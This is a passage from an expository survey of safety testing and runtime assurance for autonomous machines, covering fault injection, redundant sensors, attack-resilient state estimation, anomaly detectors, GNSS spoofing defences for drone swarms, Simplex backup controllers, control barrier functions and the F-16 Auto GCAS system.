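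Sitorus and colleagues apply adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system by using a testing program to steer several other ships. The program receives only the signals that each simulated component makes available, so it stores past signals to infer the rest. Its reward discourages abrupt turns that real ships would not make. The trained program remained effective when the team replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version. This could help after a software update, when a developer can no longer rely on the miles from earlier tests.

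### Corrupting chosen signals

Fault injection tests how a system responds to a particular fault. The tester picks a signal, a type of corruption, a start time and a duration, then runs the system and checks whether it meets the requirement. For an insulin pump, the tester might hold the glucose reading at 180 mg/dL while the simulated wearer's actual glucose falls, and check whether the pump stops delivering insulin before actual glucose reaches 70 mg/dL.

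The timing of a fault matters because the same stuck reading may be harmless after a large meal and dangerous at night. Bagchi and colleagues therefore recommend testing a large share of the possible combinations of software and physical conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With five signals, four types of corruption and a possible start time every five minutes of the day, there are 5,760 single faults to test and about 16.6 million pairs.

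Choosing faults at random tests only a small share of the possible faults, and search can help here too. Warner and colleagues' experiment is in effect fault injection guided by search. When the same position signal was corrupted by both methods, the 2,000 random corruptions caused no collisions, while the corruptions found by search caused hundreds.

Fault injection can also test monitors and fallbacks, which otherwise rarely have to respond during a test. The debris-grasping arm in the last section was tested this way. Farrell and colleagues also describe an inspection drone for underground mines, where GPS doesn't work. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land. A tester could cut the signal at many points along the route, because a response that is safe in a wide tunnel may cause a collision in a narrow one.

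Fault injection measures how often a system fails once a fault has occurred. To estimate how often the system will fail from that fault in use, engineers also need to know how often the fault occurs, which they have to learn from sensors in use. If a pump mishandles 2% of stuck readings, and readings stick once in 1,000 days, the pump fails from this cause about once in 50,000 days. This calculation also assumes that the injected faults resemble real ones in their timing and length.

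### From failures to a failure rate

Search finds failures far more often than they would occur in use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in use / probability of the scenario in the test

failure rate ≈ (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / (number of all runs)

Suppose 1 cut-in in 1,000 is very abrupt, and a car collides in 1% of abrupt cut-ins and in no others. Its true collision rate is 1 in 100,000 cut-ins, so 10,000 random runs would most likely show no collision. A tester who makes half of the 10,000 runs abrupt would see about 50 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by the 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of about 1 in 100,000.

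The estimate assumes that 1 cut-in in 1,000 is abrupt, a figure that comes from traffic data and not from the simulator. If 1 in 200 is abrupt on the roads where the car will drive, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. More simulated runs would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal this error.

An estimate can also miss failures in scenarios where the tester ran too few tests. Suppose the car also collides in 1 of every 20,000 ordinary cut-ins, which raises its true rate to about 6 in 100,000. The 5,000 ordinary runs have a 78% chance of showing none of these collisions, in which case the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000. If one does appear, its weight of about 2 adds 20 in 100,000 to the estimate, making it far too high. If the tester never runs a type of scenario, nothing in the results shows that its failures are missing.

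Warner and colleagues use their methods to find and sort failures, not to compute a failure rate. A rate would depend heavily on the errors they assume, which are independent from one step to the next. If independent errors follow a bell curve, the chance that ten in a row all exceed one standard deviation in a given direction is about 1 in 100 million. But if a bent sensor mount shifts every reading by the same amount, drawn from the same bell curve, the chance is about 16%.

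They argue that their error model represents the worst errors the sensor's specification permits, so a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the modeled one. This holds for error size, but a specification that limits only size still allows small errors that persist.

### The simulation gap

A simulator can show a failure that would not happen on the road, or miss a crash that would. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator, and the results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. The car passed in nearly all of the matching scenarios, and it failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

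When the fast and detailed simulators disagreed, the fast one had usually missed a failure. In tests of Autoware Mini, the fast simulator gives the driving software the exact positions of obstacles, so the software can't fail by misreading lidar data. SimFusion reduces this problem but does not remove it. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that SimFusion had passed using only the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one. The software failed in 20% of the pedestrian cases and 16% of the lane-change cases.

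These figures compare one simulator with another, and the detailed simulator may differ from real road conditions. Warner and colleagues also do not examine how their simulator differs from a real truck. Neither study therefore shows what share of its simulated failures would also occur in a real vehicle.

An insulin pump simulator has to imitate a patient's body. Testers can then try missed meals and stuck sensors without putting a patient at risk. But if the simulated body responds to insulin the same way all day, it will never reproduce the low overnight glucose that can follow evening exercise, and a pump that handles this badly will pass the test. Clinical trials can expose such omissions, but only in situations that participants encounter.

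Developers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by replaying a random sample of simulated scenarios on a test track. If 30 simulated failures all recur, the 3/n bound puts the share of simulated failures that are false below 10%. To look for failures that the simulator missed, developers have to replay scenarios that the system passed in simulation. If 300 of these replays produce no failures, the bound puts the share of passed scenarios that would fail on the track below 1%. Showing that this share is below one in a million would take 3 million replays without a failure.

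## Redundant sensors and the detection of false readings

Proofs and tests miss some failures, so designers also install redundant units. In triple redundancy, three units do the same job and a voter passes on the result that at least two give. Numerical readings rarely match exactly, so a voter can take the middle one instead. If three glucose sensors read 94, 97 and 180 mg/dL, it passes on 97. If only one sensor is faulty, the middle reading always stays within the range of the two good ones, however wrong the faulty one is. With only two sensors, the system could detect a disagreement but not identify which sensor was wrong.

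### When units fail together

Suppose each unit fails with probability p = 0.001 on a trip, independently of the others. The vote fails if two or three units fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

This is over 300 times less likely than the failure of a single unit, but the result depends on independence. Suppose that 5% of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a broken power supply. Shared failures alone then have a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Independent failures add less than 0.000003, so the total is still about 0.00005, roughly 18 times the original figure. Extra units barely reduce it, as the expected number of failures per million trips shows:

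| Share of failures with a common cause | One unit | Three units | Five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 53 | 50 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 501 | 500 |

The voter is a common cause too, because every result passes through it.

Sensors of different designs are less likely to fail from the same cause. A sound that disturbs one gyroscope will probably disturb others of the same model. Pixhawk, a flight controller for drones, therefore combines several motion sensors that resonate differently, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers. A dependency between different types of sensor, such as lidar and satellite navigation, can be harder to notice. A car may use its satellite position to correct lidar scans for its own movement, in which case a false position also distorts the lidar data.

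Neural networks trained on the same data can all be wrong together, because they share any gaps in that data. If each of three perception networks misses one object in 1,000, and half of those misses have causes shared by all three, a vote among them still misses about one in 2,000. The one-half figure is an assumption, but developers can estimate the real share by running the networks on the same labelled images and counting how often they miss the same object. The estimate will be too low if the test images have the same gaps as the training images. Using separate training data or different types of sensor would reduce shared misses, although thick fog degrades both cameras and lidar.

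An attacker can also make failures coincide. Bagchi and colleagues describe how Ukraine's power grid at first withstood wartime attacks surprisingly well. Coordinated attacks on its gas, hydroelectric and thermal power, combined with cyberattacks, later reduced it to about a third of its pre-invasion generating capacity. Failure probabilities are a poor guide when an adversary chooses the targets, so research on sensor attacks often assumes a maximum number of sensors that give false readings.

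### Working out the true state

In one model of sensor failure, at most s of a machine's p sensors give false readings, which can take any value, and nobody knows which sensors they are. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that this model covers ordinary faults as well as attacks.

If the sensors are identical and s of them can give false readings, the machine needs at least 2s + 1 sensors. With only 2s, the s true sensors could read 50 and the s false ones 60, and there would be no way to tell which group was correct. One more true sensor would put the true readings in the majority.

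Software's ability to recover a system's true state despite false readings depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. A group of sensors makes a system observable if their readings over time, together with the known commands, fit only one state. When up to s sensors give false readings in a linear system without measurement noise, software can always recover the true state if and only if the system remains observable after the removal of any 2s sensors. This condition is called 2s-sparse observability.

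The number is 2s because any state consistent with the assumptions disagrees with at most s sensors. If two states both fit, at most 2s sensors disagree with one or both of them, so at least p − 2s sensors agree with both. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

Suppose a car on a straight road has two position sensors and three speed sensors, and at most one of the five is false (s = 1). The car has more than 2s + 1 = 3 sensors, but it still fails the condition, because removing both position sensors leaves only speeds, which can't show where the car is. If one position sensor reads 100 metres and the other 110, and both readings advance at the measured speed, the car could be at either place. A third position sensor would show which reading is correct. With only one position sensor, which might be the false one, the car could be anywhere.

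### Acting safely without knowing the state

When the condition fails, software can list the states that remain possible and choose a command that is safe in all of them. Let h be the distance to the edge of the safe set, the states in which no harm occurs. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, require that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

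for every possible current state, where γ is the largest fraction of the distance that the system may use up in one step. Suppose the car must stay short of a wall at 130 metres, γ is 0.2, and each command simply moves the car forward. From 100 metres the car could advance by 6 metres, and from 110 metres by 4. The software therefore allows 4 metres, which is safe in both cases.

Listing the possible states can take too long for a controller, which may have only milliseconds for each command. If s of the p sensors are false, the direct method is to take each group of p − s sensors in turn, assume their readings are true, and work out which state, if any, fits all of them. With 11 sensors and 5 false ones, there are 462 groups to check. With 21 sensors and 10 false ones, there are 352,716.

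The 2025 method avoids this search. It splits the system's motion into independent parts, and each sensor that can detect a part gives a value for it. If each part has at least q + 1 sensors that can detect it, then at least q + 1 − s true sensors give the correct value, so the software can discard any value that fewer sensors give. It then adds together the most dangerous remaining value for each part. Some of the resulting combinations could not occur because they would require more than s false sensors. Including them makes the command more cautious than necessary but saves the work of ruling them out.

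Tan and colleagues simulated an unstable system with four state variables and 11 sensors, 5 of them false. Eleven identical sensors would have been enough to outvote the five false ones, but the system guaranteed only nine sensors for each part of the motion. A value needed four votes to be kept, so each part could have at most two values. Four parts give up to 16 combinations, which software can easily check. Twenty such parts would give over a million combinations, but the faster method would compare only 40 values.

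In the simulation, the system left the safe set under the ordinary controller but stayed inside with either the exact method or the faster one. The faster method kept a larger distance from the edge and changed the original commands more. A compromise version rules out impossible combinations among some of the parts, which reduces the excess caution but requires more computing.

These results assume that measurements have no noise and that some command is safe in every possible state. Under the first assumption, any disagreement between sensors proves that at least one reading is false. When there is noise, software has to tolerate small disagreements, which can hide small false signals. The second assumption may fail if one possible state requires a car to steer left and another requires it to steer right. The simulated systems had commands that acted directly on every variable, which a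 car does not have.

### Comparing readings with predictions

Software can also check a sensor against the machine's recent behaviour. It predicts the next reading from the estimated state and the last command, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual. In normal operation, residuals scatter around zero because of noise. The software combines them into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

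The chi-square test scores each moment separately:

g(k) = r(k)ᵀ S⁻¹ r(k)

Here r(k) is the list of residuals at step k, and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. With a single sensor, g is (r/σ)², where σ is the residual's standard deviation. If normal residuals follow a bell curve, g follows a chi-square distribution, and the designer can use it to look up a threshold for any false-alarm rate. For one sensor, a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires a threshold of about 15.1, which corresponds to a residual of 3.9 standard deviations.

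At 10 checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 3.6 false alarms an hour. Cutting this to one in 1,000 hours requires a threshold of just over 5.5 standard deviations, which lets larger sensor errors go undetected. An alarm also doesn't prove that a reading is false, since an unfamiliar real event, such as a sudden gust, produces large residuals too.

A small error that persists is easier to detect by adding up the evidence. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does this for errors in one direction:

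C(k) = max(0, C(k−1) + r(k)/σ − b)

The allowance b makes the sum C fall back towards zero during normal operation, and an alarm sounds when C passes a threshold. A second sum detects errors in the other direction.

Suppose a glucose sensor gives a reading every five minutes, σ is 5 mg/dL, and the readings suddenly become 5 mg/dL too high while the predictions remain correct. With b = 0.5, C rises by 0.5 per reading on average and reaches a threshold of 8 after about 16 readings, or 80 minutes. The chi-square test with a threshold of 15.1 has about a 1 in 500 chance of detecting the error at each reading, so detection takes 43 hours on average. Both tests give about one false alarm per 10,000 readings when they check for errors in both directions.

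### Tracing an alarm to a sensor

Modern machines combine readings from several sensors before estimating the state, so an alarm on an estimated quantity may not identify the false sensor. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) record which sensors contribute to each quantity and use the pattern of alarms to update the probability that each sensor is false.

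A cart balancing a pole is a simplified example. A wheel sensor helps measure only the cart's position, while a camera helps measure both the position and the pole's angle. Each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false reading. The detector raises a false alarm 1% of the time and misses 10% of false quantities. If it raises an alarm about position but not angle, the probability that the wheel sensor is false rises to about 45%, but the camera's rises to only about 5%, because a false camera reading would usually have set off both alarms. The probability that both sensors are fine is still 50%.

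Further alarms would help, but consecutive alarms are not independent evidence, particularly when the detector uses a cumulative sum that stays high after one disturbance. Andersson and Dán's calculation therefore takes the previous alarm into account. Engineers can measure false alarms in normal operation, but the missed-detection rate is harder to estimate because they have few recordings of attacks. The method treats this rate as uncertain rather than fixed.

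A controller can also gather evidence about a sensor by moving the machine. When the probability that its readings are false is neither low nor high, Andersson and Dán's software considers the commands that would keep the machine safe either way and chooses the one for which predictions with and without that sensor differ most. The method works only if the machine's response to a command depends on its state. In experiments, it controlled an inverted pendulum better than the alternatives they tested, especially during long attacks.

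### Slow errors and independent references

Residual tests can miss slow drift because the prediction depends on earlier readings from the same sensor. Suppose an estimator moves its glucose estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reading, and an ageing sensor drifts upward by 0.1 mg/dL per reading while true glucose is steady. The estimate follows the drift, so the average residual settles at 0.5 mg/dL. In the cumulative sum this counts as 0.1, well below the allowance of 0.5, so the sum tends to fall. After two days the readings are almost 58 mg/dL too high, and the test has probably not raised an alarm.

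A deliberate falsification can have the same effect, and consistency among sensors doesn't rule one out. Civilian satellite-navigation signals carry no proof of their source, so a receiver can accept false signals and compute a false position, an attack known as spoofing. One defence for a group of drones compares their reported positions with separately measured distances between them. If one drone's position is false, the distances no longer match. But if every reported position z shifts by the same amount b, then

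(zᵢ + b) − (zⱼ + b) = zᵢ − zⱼ

and every distance still matches. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, tested two such defences in simulation and found that they distinguished attacks from normal flights little better than chance. An exact version of one defence flagged 1 attack in 60, below its 5% false-alarm rate.

In a more detailed simulation, eight drones ran real autopilot software while their satellite position readings slowly shifted together. The readings ended up about 10.1 metres wrong, and the autopilots' built-in alarms did not go off in any of the 20 runs. Four drones also had an independent position reference, which could be a camera that recognises landmarks at known places. Software used the measured distances to work out the shape of the formation, then fitted that shape to the four reference positions. This reduced the typical error to 0.33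 metres for the four drones with a reference and 0.39 metres for the four without.

Park and Yoo also built a more sensitive monitor for the residuals of each drone's navigation filter, which caught some slow falsification. It detected the shift in all 20 runs at each speed from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, but in only 1 of 10 runs at half a centimetre per second. It also raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 normal runs. Unlike the independent references, the monitor cannot show where the drones are, only that something is wrong.

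References have errors of their own. If a reference can drift at up to γ centimetres per second, the alarm threshold has to allow for that drift, and in the worst case the drift also hides part of the false shift. For a shift that begins at time t₀ in a flight of length T, the slowest detectable speed is therefore

v = 2γ / (1 − t₀/T)

before allowing for noise. When the shift begins a quarter of the way through the flight, the formula gives 2.67γ. Park and Yoo measured 2.66γ plus 1.3 centimetres per second for noise. The near-perfect agreement on the slope is partly luck, since they tested only five drift rates and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.09 to 3.23. With a drift of 1 centimetre per second, the measured limit is about 4 centimetres per second, so a steady shift just below it could add up to 2.4 metres in a minute without detection.

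A single true reference can reveal a shift common to all drones. Recovering every position requires at least three true references that are not in a straight line. If f references may be false, there must be at least 2f + 1 in total, as with identical sensors, and at least f + 3 so that three true ones remain. In the simulations, the error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the references were false and 2.27 metres when half were.

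In one test, a 10% rate of joint failure among the references lowered detection from 100% to 17%. Cameras that depend on the same landmarks could fail together like this. The simulated camera reference was accurate to about 6 centimetres, but only within roughly 4 metres, because landmarks left its view beyond that distance. The whole study was simulated, with no radio equipment or physical drones, and it assumes that attackers can't falsify the measured distances.

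### How far false readings reach a car's driving

A false reading can cause harm only if the error carries through the rest of the control loop. Zhang and colleagues trace how errors pass from sensors through perception, tracking, prediction and planning to a car's movements. They find that false readings can cause braking, collisions or departures from the road, but only under conditions that many experiments leave out.

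One condition is that the error must survive sensor fusion, the merging of data from several sensors. An object missing from lidar data may still appear in camera images. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system with sensor fusion. The other 55 may therefore be less dangerous than they appear, although some published attacks do defeat sensor fusion.

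Tracking software tolerates an object that briefly disappears, so an error usually has to last for several images before the car reacts. A false object generally has to appear close to the car to cause hard braking, and nearby objects are harder to fake because sensors record them in more detail. Some errors matter only in certain traffic situations. For example, a late detection may be harmless on an empty road but cause a collision at a junction.

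The effect of a false reading on a car's driving also depends on the design of its software. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths the paths of detected objects and may not predict the movement of an object that is barely moving. A small error in a parked car's position might therefore have no effect in Apollo but cause unnecessary braking in a simplified research system.

Later stages of processing can also make an error worse. If a falsely detected vehicle at medium range seems to be moving into the car's path, prediction software can forecast an imminent collision, and the car brakes. Errors in the car's own position spread especially widely because perception, prediction and planning all use that position to locate other objects.

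Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with recordings of real drives. An error of less than 1 metre in the car's position made the prediction software forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. In a separate test, delaying the lidar data by one second caused a system that fused lidar and camera data to miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. No car responded to the errors in either test, so the results show that false data can corrupt predictions and fused detections, but not how often a crash would follow.

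## Switching to a simpler backup controller

A learned controller can choose a dangerous command even when every sensor reading is correct, so redundant sensors, which guard against false readings, are not enough. Runtime assurance monitors an unverified controller in operation and overrides it before it causes harm. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. A high-performance controller, often a neural network, normally runs the machine. A backup controller is less capable, but engineers have verified it. A decision module chooses between them in every control cycle.

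Lui Sha introduced the Simplex architecture for control systems. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). It suits neural networks because the safety argument doesn't require proving anything about the network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers in aircraft.

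### One control cycle

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs v²/12 metres to stop from speed v, which is 33.3 metres at 20 m/s. The controllers issue a new command every 0.1 seconds.

The decision module has to predict the car's next state and check whether the backup could still stop the car in time from there. With the obstacle 35 metres away, the network outputs a command to accelerate at 3 m/s². The car could still stop in time at this point, so a module that checked only the current state would accept the command. But by the next cycle the car would be 33.0 metres from the obstacle and would need 34.3 metres to stop. The decision module therefore rejects the command, and the backup brakes. If the network had output a command to brake at 2 m/s², the car would have had 33.0 metres left and needed 32.7, so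 the module would have accepted the command.

Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine in its safe set indefinitely, and let Next(x, u) be the reachable set one cycle after command u in state x. The switching rule is:

apply u if Next(x, u) lies entirely inside R; otherwise, use the backup

If the machine starts in R, it never leaves. The decision module accepts a command only if every state it can lead to is in R. When the module rejects a command, the backup takes over from a state in R, and by the definition of R, every state the machine then passes through is also in R. This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it still holds after the developer retrains the network or an attacker takes control of it, as long as the decision module and the backup are intact.

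Engineers rarely know R exactly. If their estimate is too small, the module switches too early, and if it is too large, the module may switch too late for the backup to prevent harm.

### Three ways to decide

One option is to calculate a region inside R before deployment and store it. Nesti and colleagues use an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx < 1, where the matrix P is chosen so that the ellipsoid fits inside R. Checking a state then takes a few multiplications. But an ellipsoid may fit R poorly, and a region that has to hold under all conditions includes only the states the backup can manage in the worst conditions.

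The decision module can instead compute reachable sets during operation. It then has to consider only the present situation, such as the road's current slope, so it can often leave the network in control for longer. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that accurate methods for nonlinear systems are usually too slow to finish within a control cycle. A designer can make the module switch to the backup whenever the computation doesn't finish in time, which preserves safety but adds interventions.

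A control barrier function changes the command instead of replacing the controller. The designer chooses a function h that is at least 0 on the states to be kept and negative outside them. For a machine whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, every command has to satisfy the barrier inequality:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes under command u, and α is a positive number that the designer sets. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is 0 and may not fall at all. In each cycle, the software solves

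minimise ‖u − u_network‖², subject to the barrier inequality and the limits of the actuators

so the machine executes the permitted command closest to the one that the network proposed.

For the car, let h = d − v²/12, the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. With u as the acceleration, h changes at the rate −v − v·u/6, and the inequality becomes

u ≤ 6·(α·h/v − 1)

At 60 metres and 20 metres per second, h is 26.7. With α at 0.5 per second, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. With α at 1, it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At the edge, where h is 0, the limit is −6 m/s², which is the most the brakes can deliver, so the car always has a permitted command. This works because h accounts for the stopping distance. If h were set equal to d, its rate of change would be −v whatever the command, so the software could not adjust it.

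Finding a valid h is much harder for complicated machines. Jäger and colleagues add that the optimisation can have no solution when constraints conflict, and that small fluctuations near the edge can make the command jump back and forth. The optimisation is also harder to finish on time for machines whose motion does not depend linearly on the command. Still, engineers have taken the method beyond small robots, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16 jet.

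### Committing to a path with a safe ending

A machine that plans several seconds ahead can check a whole path at once. The gatekeeper algorithm joins part of the main planner's path to a backup path, which must reach a set of states where a backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The software commits to the combined path only after checking that every part is safe. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) shows that this finite check guarantees safety for all future time, because the machine can stay in the set where the path ends.

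For example, a drone might fly at 5 metres per second, need 5 metres to stop, and be able to hover safely after stopping. If its sensors have confirmed 20 metres of free space, it can commit to flying on for 3 seconds, or 15 metres, and then braking. A second later it tries to make a new plan. If its sensors have confirmed more free space by then, the new plan replaces the old one. If dust has blocked the view, no new plan can be confirmed as safe, so the drone keeps the old one, flies for 2 more seconds, then brakes and stops within the space it had already confirmed.

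According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a related method called model predictive shielding fixes the switching time in advance. The gatekeeper algorithm tries the latest time first and works backwards until it finds a safe one, which gives the main planner as much time as possible. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) stresses the importance of a good backup path, since a poor one forces an early switch.

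### Trials with learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system around a small neural network that balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm. They ran the network under Linux and put the monitor, the backup and the motor control in an isolated part of the same chip. The monitor checked the pendulum every 2 milliseconds and switched to the backup if xᵀPx reached 1. It also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. In 10,000 measurements, the full exchange with the network took at most 3.98 milliseconds, within the limit of 4 milliseconds.

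When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup controller steadied it. The team left out the prediction of the next state, partly to save time and partly because the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. This omission never caused a failure in their experiments, but it means the argument for the switching rule does not strictly apply.

Their second machine was a rover in a corridor, where the monitor used lidar distances to set three zones. The first two limited the rover's speed to 1.5 and 1 metre per second, and the third stopped it until a person confirmed it could continue. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second, the zones limited the speed and the rover finished without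 stopping.

Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller than full speed would require, because the corridor was only 2 metres wide and the network could not normally command more than 1 metre per second. This was a weakness because safety then depended on the network, the untrusted component, and the attack removed its speed limit. The rover still avoided the walls, but the experiments were demonstrations and too few to give a failure rate.

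Jäger and colleagues tested a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The states from which the backup controller can recover depend on how the path bends, so they computed a separate region of such states for each range of curvature. The decision module estimates which curvatures lie ahead and requires only that the robot be in the regions for those curvatures. A robot approaching a gentle left bend therefore doesn't have to be in a state from which it could also handle a sharp right one. The module could choose between two versions of the backup, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one.

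They first simulated the same equations they had used to compute the regions. In 1,000 runs for each of four set-ups, they reversed the main controller's steering for 3 seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path, even though the module predicted only one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. When the module switched, the robot was on average 0.439 metres off the path with both backups available and 0.406 metres off with only the slower one, so having both gave only modest extra freedom.

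The physical robot behaved differently. The table combines its trials on circular paths of three curvatures, with each backup alone and with both.

| Prediction (seconds ahead) | Interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

Predicting one cycle ahead was sufficient in theory, but on the real robot it failed in more than half of the interventions because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. A longer prediction gave the backup more room, but the team chose its length by trial and error, so the original proof does not cover it. All three violations with a half-second prediction happened when both backups were available. Having both had allowed later switching in simulation, but it used up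 some of the margin that the real robot needed.

The team then had a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, drive the robot on an urban test track with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the backup controller took over once per run on average, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. In the circular trials, the decision module took 0.03 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle on average and 4.13 at worst. That is fast enough for a robot with two state variables, but computing the regions in advance took about 100 minutes per backup controller and would take far longer with more variables.

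### Simplex for perception

A backup controller cannot avoid an obstacle that the system has not detected. Perception Simplex therefore adds a second obstacle detector that uses geometry instead of learning. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, it would find any obstacle at least 0.7 metres tall within 50 metres. The car must then drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. If the learned detector misses an obstacle that the geometric one finds, the car brakes.

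Since the detector has no lane information, the car also brakes for objects beside its path. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the network's lane detection, so that the car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, stops accelerating for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. The safety layer also reports missed obstacles to the network's planner, which can then propose a new route. The car brakes only if the new route is also unsafe.

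Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer to use unverified information. Bansal and colleagues argue that a safety layer monitoring obstacle detection may use unverified lane detection if neither function depends on the other. If only obstacle detection fails, lane detection is still correct and the car is still safe. If lane detection fails, the car is in danger whether or not the safety layer uses it, because the car may drift into oncoming traffic. They rule out using a function that supplies obstacle detection, since one fault could then disable both the network and its safety layer.

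The argument does not cover both functions failing at once, and the risk in that case rises when the safety layer borrows lane information. Suppose a lane fault and an obstacle fault each have a 50% chance of causing a dangerous action, and the lane fault has a 40% chance of misleading the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues' formulas then give a risk of 75% with no safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex, and 60% with Perception Simplex using lane information. Joint failure is also more plausible than their definition of independence suggests. Two functions that don't feed data to each other can still share a camera, and in their tests one network performed both functions.

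The team tested the lane information in a driving simulator, running each system 10 times in each scenario. To make the network miss a parked obstacle, they replayed commands from a drive with no obstacle.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
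| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The improvement from 1 to 7 completed routes is unlikely to be due to chance. The lack of collisions is weaker evidence, because 10 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. The case for safety depends on the proof, which assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. In a different simulator, telling the planner about the obstacle let the car complete 29 of 39 routes. The team has not yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

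Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models too, and would use test results to set the monitor's thresholds. Their paper is a research agenda, so it offers no evidence on how well this would work.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the high-performance controller. Hard turns can make a pilot lose consciousness, and a busy pilot can lose track of the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning, compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if a crash is imminent.

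Testers flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries before Auto GCAS entered service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated, and they may differ only because the organisations last updated them at different times. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the test team's meeting with one of the survivors, a trainee who had passed out under g-forces. The Air Force still maintained the system on its F-16s in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

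When the pilot is unconscious, it is fairly clear that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The counts are therefore good evidence that a simple monitor can save lives in service. However, they come from organisations that developed the system, and they leave out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Those figures are needed to support the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The counts are also weak evidence about neural networks, which may fail in ways that pilots don't.

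### Where switching can fail

If the error in the estimated state has a known limit, the decision module can check every state within that limit. Suppose the car's measured distance may be up to 2 metres too long and its measured speed up to 0.5 metres per second too low. At a measured 20 metres per second, the car then has to allow 37.0 metres for stopping instead of 33.3. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) applies the same idea to planned paths. It checks a tube of states around the backup path, inside which a robust controller can keep the machine.

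A safety margin can only cover errors of limited size, so it cannot cover a lidar that stops reporting obstacles. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that Auto GCAS not intervene when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This avoids a violent manoeuvre based on false data but leaves the pilot without protection. Recovering when sensors are corrupted requires other methods.

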